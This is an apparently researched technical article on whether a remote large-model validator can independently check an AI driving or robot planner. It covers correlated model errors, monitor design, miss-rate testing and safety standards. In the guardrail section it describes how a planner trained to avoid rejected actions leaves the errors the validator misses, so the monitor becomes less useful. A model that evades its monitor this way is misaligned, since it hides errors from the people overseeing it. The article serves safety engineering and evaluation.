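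Verifiers helped most with logic and maths, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. They helped less with factual questions, because recognising a wrong fact takes the same knowledge as supplying the right one. Some driving errors, such as a path that runs into a wall, are also easier to check for than to avoid when planning. Recognising wet cement or a police cordon is more like recalling a fact, and a validator that lacks the knowledge can't make up for it by checking carefully.

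### Two reviewers and 150 planted errors

A second model reviewing the same work might catch errors that the first model missed. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (Python code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64 (42.7%). The difference is statistically significant, but it does not show that independence was the cause, because GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer in this test. It found 64 errors in a single review, while Claude's three reviews found 56, 37 and 29.

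Two reviews by GPT-5.4 are therefore a better comparison. On the 29 pieces for which all the reviews worked, the GPT-5.4 pair found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference.

Song's counts also imply that GPT-5.4, as second reviewer, missed 69% of the 94 errors that Claude's best review missed, compared with 57% of all the errors, so its misses were not independent of Claude's. A second review by Claude missed about 91% of the 94 and at least 75% of all the errors. Both second reviewers did worse on the errors that the first had missed, by broadly similar amounts, so much of the mixed pair's advantage seems to come from GPT-5.4 finding more errors in general.

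Using a different but weaker model as the reviewer did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, of 24.0%. Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed its own work in a fresh session and 27.1% when it did so in the conversation where it had written the work. The small difference between Claude's two scores suggests that a fresh session does little to help a model review its own work independently.

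The results have other weaknesses. Claude both wrote the documents and planted the errors, and planted errors may differ from natural ones. A program matched line numbers and keywords to decide whether a review had found an error. The keywords were Korean, but 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's best run were in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's findings. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could open files, and Song has no record of which folder it was working in.

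### What agreement and disagreement reveal

A validator can also solve the problem itself and compare answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) did this with four large models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved the problem without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer became the final answer.

Liu also measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different families. If two models have the same error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

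share of one model's errors that the other also makes = e + ρ × (1 − e)

The table applies this to two models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Relationship between the models | Error correlation | Share of one model's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 10% |
| Different families | 0.47 | 52% |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.52 | 57% |
| Same model, asked again | 0.68 | 71% |

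Choosing a validator from a different family from the planner's lowers the share by only about five percentage points, which leaves it more than five times the share for independent errors. The table is only an illustration, because the correlations come from text benchmarks and a driving planner and its validator would rarely have equal error rates.

Agreement among all four models was much stronger evidence of a correct answer on some subjects than on others. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, 77% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. On some of the science questions, all four models had applied the same convention where it did not fit, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Comparing answers cannot expose an error that all the models make, and a shared habit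 such as treating every flat grey surface as pavement could cause one on the road.

Disagreement can be a useful warning even if the second model doesn't write anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first one's answer and measure how improbable it finds each word or part of a word:

surprise = exp(− average of ln p)

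Here *p* is the probability that the second model gave each piece of the answer. The surprise is 2 if every piece has a probability of 50%, and 100 if every piece has a probability of 1%. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. Reading an answer is much quicker than writing one, which would help a remote validator meet its deadline. But the operator needs access to the probabilities, which rules out hosted models that return only text.

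The team measured the signal by its AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer scores as more suspicious than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, the AUROC averaged 0.73 for the second model's surprise and 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model's signal is useful when a planner is confidently wrong, because the planner's own confidence gives no warning.

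A verifier from another family was not always better, however. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B judged the answers of its smaller relative Llama-1B better than Qwen2.5-7B did, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.79. On trivia questions without a reference text, the figures were 0.94 and 0.74. Llama-3-8B also knew more of the trivia answers, which may partly explain the gap. On grade-school maths, both scored 0.65, although Qwen solved 90% of the problems and Llama-3-8B 61%. These results go against a simple rule that the validator must come from another family, and an operator would do better to test both kinds on the planner's own mistakes.

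### Shared blind spots in images

Many text models were trained on much the same internet text, so the correlations between their errors may not carry over to models that assess camera images, for which there is less evidence. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) examines where in an image vision-language models make mistakes when reading a grid. In Qwen3-VL, the main blind spots were in the same places across model sizes. In the InternVL family, they differed between sizes, as did those of the underlying vision encoders, which turn an image into numbers for the language model. Later training made many of the encoders' blind spots less severe but did not remove them all.

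This matters for a car like the one built by Ma and colleagues, which runs the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on board. A larger Qwen3-VL in the cloud might miss a detail in the same part of the image as the onboard model. A large InternVL model checking a small one might not share its errors in this way, even though the two have the same name. Operators should therefore ask which vision encoder each model uses as well as who developed it.

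Models from separate developers can also make the same mistake about an image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents questions on which three separately trained models all gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, and barely reacted when the relevant part of the image changed. The search found only 11 such cases in three benchmarks, but its strict criteria would have excluded many other shared errors, so the result doesn't show how common they are. Gangisetty and colleagues found that all six open models they tested relied too little on the road image, but models that share this weakness can still fail on different scenes.

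### Five copies of a robot policy

The closest measurement on a robot comes from *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026), which trained five copies of a control policy for a robot arm that picks a particular sweet from a cluttered table. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values for training. A monitor compared the movements the five copies proposed and treated a wide spread as a sign of danger.

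Over 480 attempts, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.525, barely better than guessing. When the policy failed in a familiar setting, the copies tended to propose the same wrong movement. Using the average of the five movements as a correction made things worse.

The data contained clear signs of failure that disagreement among the five copies could not reveal. A monitor trained on examples of success and failure reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the same data. Its training examples were simulated attempts with the same kinds of disturbance, such as objects moved by up to 5 centimetres, and the team expects its predictions to be unreliable beyond that range.

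These copies are an extreme case, because they have the same design and training data. A large validator differs from the planner in size and usually has much broader training, so their errors should overlap less. But the result does mean that a company can't retrain its planner several times and count the copies as independent checks.

### When the validator taught the planner

Distilling a planner from the larger model that later validates it links the two more closely. The larger model will tend to approve errors the planner inherited from it, but it may detect errors caused by what the planner failed to learn.

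*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a small driving planner, based on Qwen3-1.7B, failing to learn from the Qwen3-8B planner it was distilled from. In one scene that calls for a turn, the large model follows the human driver's path while the small one continues almost straight. Neither path causes a collision, so a simple collision check would pass both. The large model could catch the mistake by comparing the small one's path with its own.

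On 5,119 scenes, the small planner's collision rate averaged 0.138% and the large one's averaged 0.101%. Even if the small planner collided in every scene where the large one did, they would share at most about 73% of the small planner's collisions. The actual overlap could be lower, because the totals don't show which scenes had collisions. The rates amount to only about seven and five scenes, so this limit is very uncertain, and nobody tested the large model as a validator.

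Both planners also received the same written list of nearby vehicles and people from a separate detection system, so any omission in the list would affect both.

The training method might weaken one way of catching errors. The small planner wrote its own plans, the large one gave its probability for every possible next piece of text, and training moved the small planner's probabilities towards the large one's. This directly reduces the disagreement that Gorbett and Jana use as a warning. If the large planner later validated the small one's plans, its low surprise at them might only mean that the distillation had worked.

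Judges also tend to prefer models trained on their own text. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained models on text from different large models, had those large models judge the results, and found this bias in most pairings. The bias was stronger when the trained models were smaller, possibly because small models mainly pick up surface features such as format. The test compared general written answers rather than plans, but the bias could also affect onboard planners, which are small by necessity. A validator should probably judge the planned path without reading any explanation the planner has written in the validator's style.

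### Filtering the lessons in a simulator

Developers can remove some of the teacher's mistakes before the planner learns them. In *Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations*, Huang, You and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated delivery robot. Gemini 3.0 Flash looked at a traffic scene and chose a strategy, such as stopping, yielding or overtaking. The robot then carried it out, and the team kept the example only if there was no collision. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,000 examples.

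On 200 new scenes, the trained model chose the right strategy 96% of the time, compared with 86% for Gemini and 42% for Qwen3-VL-8B before training. It also answered in 1.7 seconds instead of 11.6. Filtering may have helped it overtake its teacher, but the team did not train a second model on unfiltered examples, so how much it helped is unknown. The trained model also had the advantage of learning from the same kind of simulator-checked labels that the test used.

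If Gemini then validated this planner by comparing strategies, it would reject at least 10% of the planner's good decisions. The planner chose wrongly in 8 of the 200 scenes and Gemini in 28. Even if Gemini was wrong in all 8 of the planner's bad scenes, it was wrong in 20 of the 192 scenes where the planner was right. Its miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of those 8 scenes it also got wrong.

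The filter removes only mistakes that lead to a collision in the simulator, so an example in which the vehicle fails to give way to an ambulance but doesn't hit it would stay in the training set. A large validator is supposed to catch this kind of mistake. Filtering by collisions is worthwhile for the planner, but it does little to make the teacher a suitable validator.

### The nearest tests in driving

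Two recent driving studies use a checker on a planner but don't test whether it matters if both come from the same model family. In *Drive the Thoughts* (August 2026), the planner writes out its reasoning before it produces a path, and a judge model assesses whether the two are consistent. The best version is also told where the path lies relative to the lanes. This could catch a car that plans to yield and then drives on. But if the planner reasons that a closed street is clear and drives into it, its reasoning and path agree, so a consistency check alone would find no fault.

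*Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (November 2026) has a planner propose several paths and a small trained network choose among them. The network is much simpler than the planner and learns from the quality of the paths rather than the likelihood the planner assigned to them, so it can pick a path that the planner rated less likely. But it learns only how the candidates for one scene compare with each other. If every candidate is unsafe, it still ranks one first, whereas a validator must be able to reject them all.

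## What would make a validator independent enough to count in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as consisting of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. Each claim rests on narrower ones, down to claims that engineers can check by measurement or proof.

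Suppose a company claims that its delivery robot carries out an unsafe plan in fewer than one decision in a million. It could support this with four narrower claims:

- The onboard planner makes an unsafe plan at most once in 10,000 decisions.
- The remote validator misses at most 1% of those plans.
- If no verdict arrives before the deadline, the robot adopts its fallback.
- The fallback is safe wherever the robot may use it.

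Here the company credits the validator with a hundredfold reduction in unsafe plans. If the validator misses 1% of unsafe plans in a general test but 50% of those the planner produces, it only halves the rate, to one in 20,000, which is 50 times the company's figure. The claim about missing verdicts also matters, because if the robot went ahead without a verdict in 1% of cases, about 2% of unsafe plans would get through instead of 1%.

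The independence the validator needs therefore depends on how much credit the company wants to claim for it. For a twofold reduction, the validator may miss up to half of the planner's errors. The company can also claim no credit and run the validator as an extra precaution, but the rest of the safety argument then has to hold without it.

### Measures against shared errors

Each way in which a planner and a validator can become coupled has its own countermeasure, and none is complete.

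| What the two share | Measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The camera image | Give the validator another sensor's data, a map or a list of road closures | Heavy snow can affect several sensors, and maps go out of date |
| Training data | Choose a validator trained on other sources | Developers draw on much of the same public data |
| A base model or training recipe | Choose a validator from another model family | Different families still share many errors |
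| Lessons, because the validator taught the planner | Choose a validator that had no part in the training | It may have learned from the same teacher |
| Labels or a definition of safety | Have a separate team write the test labels | Both teams may overlook the same hazard |
| The planner's account of the scene | Send only the image and the planned path | The validator cannot spot a faulty assumption in the account |

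Using a validator from a different model family is easy, but in the illustration based on Liu's correlations, it reduced the overlap in errors by only about five percentage points. Giving the validator information that the planner lacks can reduce the overlap more. For example, wet cement may look like dry pavement to any model that sees the same photograph, but a contractor's closure notice would reveal it. The data centre can store such notices, so they use none of the robot's bandwidth, but they help only if someone has reported the closure.

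The validator can first judge the image and the path without seeing the planner's reasoning. It can then use that reasoning to change an acceptance to a rejection, but not the reverse. This takes longer and probably causes more false alarms.

Geometric and rule-based checks, such as a program that calculates distances from a laser scan, are the strongest protection against errors from shared training data because they have no training data. But they cover only hazards that engineers can write down as rules, and Li and colleagues found that this is hard to do for semantic errors. A check that is small enough to verify and runs on board also keeps working when the link fails.

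### The case for modular guardrails

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (February 2026) makes independence part of the definition of a guardrail. A guardrail must not share parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the model it monitors. Its designers should also minimise the training text and safety labels the two share. Every plan and command must pass through the guardrail before it reaches the motors.

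The paper argues that a robot needs several separate checks, which engineers can test and replace one at a time, because no single safeguard is enough. Training a planner to be safe leaves nothing to stop a bad action when the training fails. A physical filter can prevent collisions but cannot recognize when the context makes handing someone a knife dangerous. A large model may understand the context, but it cannot guarantee physical safety and is too slow to prevent a collision. This is a good argument for using more than one kind of check, but it is less convincing as proof that this particular architecture is necessary, because the paper reports no experiments.

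One of its examples shows how a slow model and a fast onboard check could work together. A household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitor sets a keep-out zone around the child with a radius of 1 metre, rather than the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. The onboard check can enforce that distance without modelling burn risk, and the robot can still put the pan down further away. A fixed rule against hot objects near children might instead freeze the robot with the pan in its hand.

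The paper also acknowledges a problem with its definition. Models from different sources, such as Qwen, Llama, Gemini and GPT, can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. They can therefore fail together, which weakens them as independent checks. The paper calls for ways to measure that dependence but does not provide one.

Another of its proposals, that planners learn to avoid actions the guardrails would reject, could reduce independence. Suppose a planner makes 100 unsafe plans in a million decisions and the validator misses 10 of them. Training then removes the 90 that the validator would have caught. The planner now makes only 10 unsafe plans, but the validator still misses all 10. Multiplying the planner's new error rate by the validator's old 10% miss rate in a safety case would give one uncaught error in a million decisions, which is ten times too low.

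### When learned information may enter the safety layer

Simple onboard monitors often stop a vehicle unnecessarily because they have so little information. In Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, a simple laser-based detector backs up a car's learned driving model. There is a proof that the detector finds every obstacle tall enough for its distance:

obstacle height ≥ k × distance + b

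The constants *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. Engineers can use this condition to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time. But the detector has no information about lanes, so the car may brake hard for an obstacle in the next lane.

The learned driving model does detect lanes. Synergistic Simplex (Bansal et al., May 2026) lets the monitor use such learned outputs under certain conditions. The conditions depend on how the learned function is connected to obstacle detection, which the monitor backs up.

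| Connection to obstacle detection | Example | May the monitor use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: neither uses the other's output | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: obstacle detection uses its output | Image preparation | No, because one fault could disable both the detector and the monitor |
| Downstream: it uses the output of obstacle detection | Route planning | Not under this analysis, because the link would create a loop |

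The original guarantee is that a fault in obstacle detection alone never causes an unsafe outcome. It still holds when the monitor uses lane information, provided the lane information is correct. If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the guarantee does not apply, and the probability of an unsafe outcome depends on three numbers:

- *f₁* is the probability that a lane fault leads directly to an unsafe outcome.
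- *f₂* is the probability that an obstacle-detection fault does so if the monitor doesn't intervene.
- *f₃* is the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor.

The last column uses made-up values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5.

| Design | Probability of an unsafe outcome when both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 90% |
| Monitor without lane information | f₁ | 50% |
| Monitor with lane information | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 70% |

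Using lane information therefore preserves the formal guarantee but makes the monitor less useful in cases the guarantee does not cover. For example, if a fault in that information places an obstacle in the wrong lane, the car may only ease off the accelerator when it should brake.

In return, the car stops less often. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with ten runs per design. When the learned model missed an obstacle in the next lane, the car finished its route in one run without lane information and in seven with it, and it never collided. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time with the learned model alone and always stopped with either monitored version. The guarantee assumes that sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a child running into the road.

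A remote validator that receives a plan is downstream in this scheme, because the planner used obstacle detection to make the plan. The analysis therefore doesn't justify relaxing the onboard monitor when the validator accepts a plan. The simplest way to protect the guarantee is to let verdicts only add caution, so that a rejection may trigger the fallback but an acceptance never switches off an onboard check. The monitor also has to cover the fallback, since a mistaken rejection could otherwise stop the car in a dangerous place.

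Information can also flow from the monitor to the planner. In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor can send the planner the limit its action broke and request another action. It takes over only if the new action also fails. In a separate simulator, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle it had initially missed. A validator could also return the reason for a rejection, provided the system limits the number of retries.

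### Measuring joint failures

Because a diagram of connections leaves out shared training, engineers also have to test for joint failures. A test could have four steps:

1. **Collect the planner's own errors.** People review a random sample of its decisions with the benefit of hindsight, using later footage and other sensors. They must not rely on the validator's alarms to find errors, because the ones it misses would never enter the sample.
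2. **Run the validator on them.** It should get each plan exactly as it would in service, with the same image compression, prompt, model version and time limit.
3. **Run it on other unsafe plans.** These might come from a different planner, and should involve similar hazards.
4. **Compare the two miss rates.**

Suppose the validator misses 45 of 300 errors made by the planner (15%) and 15 of 300 other errors (5%). The difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The safety case has to use the 15% miss rate.

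The threefold difference suggests coupling but does not prove it, since this planner's errors may be harder to recognise. Engineers can check by running a third model with no known link to the planner on the same two sets. If its miss rates are also 15% and 5%, the planner's errors are probably harder for any model to recognise, and the validator needs better information. If it misses 5% of both, the link between planner and validator is more likely the cause, and a different validator may help.

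### How many errors the test needs

If the validator's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all of *n* unrelated errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, this chance must be no more than 5% at a miss rate of 1%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 299

The team therefore needs about 300 planner errors, and the validator must catch them all. The table also shows how many decisions it would take to collect them if the planner makes one error in every 10,000 decisions.

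| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed, with no misses | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 299 | About 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 30 million |

A fleet of 100 robots, each making one decision every 3 seconds for ten hours a day, would make three million decisions in two and a half days. Finding the errors is harder. If a reviewer spends 10 seconds on each decision, checking them all would take over 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Software could pick out suspicious cases, but it might overlook the same errors as the planner.

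A good validator can also fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 errors. With one miss, the team needs a total of 473 errors to support the same claim, and with two it needs 628. The team should decide in advance how many errors to collect and how many misses to allow, because stopping as soon as the result looks good would overstate the confidence.

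The errors must also come from separate incidents, not consecutive frames of the same one. Rare hazards need their own samples. If only 10 of the 300 errors involve hand signals and the validator catches all 10, its miss rate on hand signals could still be as high as 26%.

The test takes longer as the planner improves. At one error per million decisions, collecting 300 errors takes about 300 million decisions, or 250,000 hours at 1,200 decisions an hour.

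Splitting the claim between planner and validator does not reduce the driving needed, because three million decisions in which nothing unsafe got past both would directly support the claim that fewer than one in a million does. But the split lets the company reuse the recorded errors to test a new validator. At 10 seconds per answer, the validator can work through 300 of them in 50 minutes.

### What simulated errors leave out

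A simulator can produce errors much faster. If engineers choose scenes in which the planner fails once in 100 decisions, 300 errors take 30,000 decisions instead of three million. But the mix of errors differs from the mix on the street. Suppose a validator misses 2% of errors that involve rain and 20% of those that involve hand signals. If hand signals account for 20% of errors in the simulator and 60% on the street, and rain accounts for the rest, the validator misses 5.6% of errors in the test and 12.8% in service. Engineers can correct for this only if they know the real mix.

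How the test errors arise also matters. Bansal and colleagues simulated missed detections by recording the car's controls on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle in place. This fairly tests whether the monitor stops the car after a missed detection, but it cannot show which obstacles the learned model would actually miss or whether a large validator would miss the same ones.

A simulator may be a learned model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that predict what will happen after an action, some of which developers use to test other systems. The value of such a test depends on how independent the simulator is from the system under test and how well it covers real operating conditions. Engineers can state and check the assumptions of a physics-based simulator, but a learned one may have gaps wherever its training data did. If a company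 trains its planner, validator and simulator on the same driving logs, wet cement may be missing from all three, and the test will never include it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that new UN rules on automated driving require simulation, track tests and road tests, and that draft guidance for the rules covers how to assess a simulation's credibility. The most useful check for a validator would be to recreate a sample of real planner errors in the simulator and see whether the validator misses the same errors in the real and simulated versions.

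### What the standards require

The main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Part 9 covers splitting safety requirements between elements and analysing dependent failures, and includes an annex on how to identify such failures. The 2018 edition is still current, although ISO plans to revise it.

ISO 26262 assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Engineers can sometimes meet a demanding requirement with two elements that each satisfy a lower level, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, each element has to meet the original level. It would be hard to show that a planner and validator with the same base model are independent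 enough for the lower levels. Showing that the validator meets the original level would be even harder, because the evidence would have to cover the model, the data centre and the radio link.

ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctions and does not cover a system's nominal performance. A validator that runs exactly as designed but mistakes wet cement for pavement has not malfunctioned. Its error falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when the intended function is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 with safety cases for autonomous products. A planner and a validator need a dependent-failure analysis that includes the shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers, and the 2019 paper on ASILs proposes ways to extend the analysis to them.

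ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out how to use runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. The complex function, which may be a learned planner, does not need conventional certification evidence. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function (the fallback) must all be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously. The designer must also quantify all delays from sensor input to the end of the recovery, and should specify an acceptable false-alarm rate.

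F3269 does not relax its requirements for a monitor that is learned or remote. Under the standard, components may not directly trust data from an unassured source. An input manager must first check that the data is valid and consistent, for example that a compass reading lies between 0 and 360 degrees. It could check that a remote model's verdict is recent and correctly formatted, but not that "accept" is the right answer. A large remote model would therefore fit more naturally beside the planner, as part of the complex function, where it would receive no safety credit.

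The standard also restricts operation to situations that both a monitor and a recovery function cover:

permitted operation = situations the monitors cover ∩ situations the recovery functions cover

If a remote validator were the only monitor for some hazard, a drone would need a usable link wherever it might meet that hazard. It would also have to stay where it could hover or land safely after a rejection.

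Bansal and colleagues read ISO 26262 and DO-178C, the corresponding standard for aircraft software, as barring a safety layer from using learned outputs that nobody can verify. They try to justify an exception with a proof, but it covers lane detection, not verdicts from a large model.

### Rules on remote assistance

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles include a role close to a validator's. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a remote intervention operator as a person outside the vehicle who may, among other things, confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary. The operator may not drive, and the automated system remains responsible for the driving task. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current version dates from 24 March 2026.

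Under the 2022 definition, a large model cannot fill this role because it is not a person. If the vehicle depends on such a model, the manufacturer would presumably have to declare it as an external function of the automated driving system, since the application must describe any backend the system needs. The approval authority would then assess the model along with the rest of the system, but declaring it does not by itself make it count toward the safety case.

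In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must use a safety case and a safety management system, both open to review by the authorities, to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also monitor the vehicles in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single pass mark for performance. A manufacturer could therefore include a remote validator in its argument, but it would have to persuade the assessor to accept it.

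The rules give little guidance on how to do that. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists remote assistance and connectivity among the topics that the first version does not address. The text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. A proposal for the second version would distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. A validator that flags plans might count as monitoring, while one that can veto them looks more like intervention.

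The UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. A parallel version for other countries, including the United States and China, is only a template, and the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026. Germany published an ordinance on remote driving in December 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In remote driving, a person controls the vehicle from a distance, which is different from checking a planner's decisions.

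### What an update does to the evidence

According to ASTM, one benefit of runtime assurance is that a company can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the monitor still keeps the aircraft within safe limits. This benefit doesn't extend to updating a validator that serves as the monitor, because its miss rate was measured on the old version.

If only the validator changes, the company can test the new version on its library of recorded planner errors. The developer must not have trained that version on those errors. This is hard to ensure with a hosted model because every test sends the errors to the provider. A contract can forbid training on them, and the company can also hold some back for a final test before each release.

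An update to the planner weakens the evidence more, because it changes which errors the planner makes. Suppose the new planner no longer makes half of the 300 errors in the library but makes some new kinds. The validator caught all 150 that remain, which supports a miss rate below 2% for errors of those kinds, but the library contains no evidence about the new ones. The company has to collect errors from the new planner, and until it has enough, the safety case should give the validator less credit or none.

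The EU rules provide for an identification number for the software relevant to a vehicle's approval. If the approval relies on a remote validator, this number should probably cover the validator's version too. If the provider then changed the model without notice, the whole fleet would be running software that no longer matched its approval. The company would need a fixed version, advance notice before that version is withdrawn, and enough time to test the replacement.
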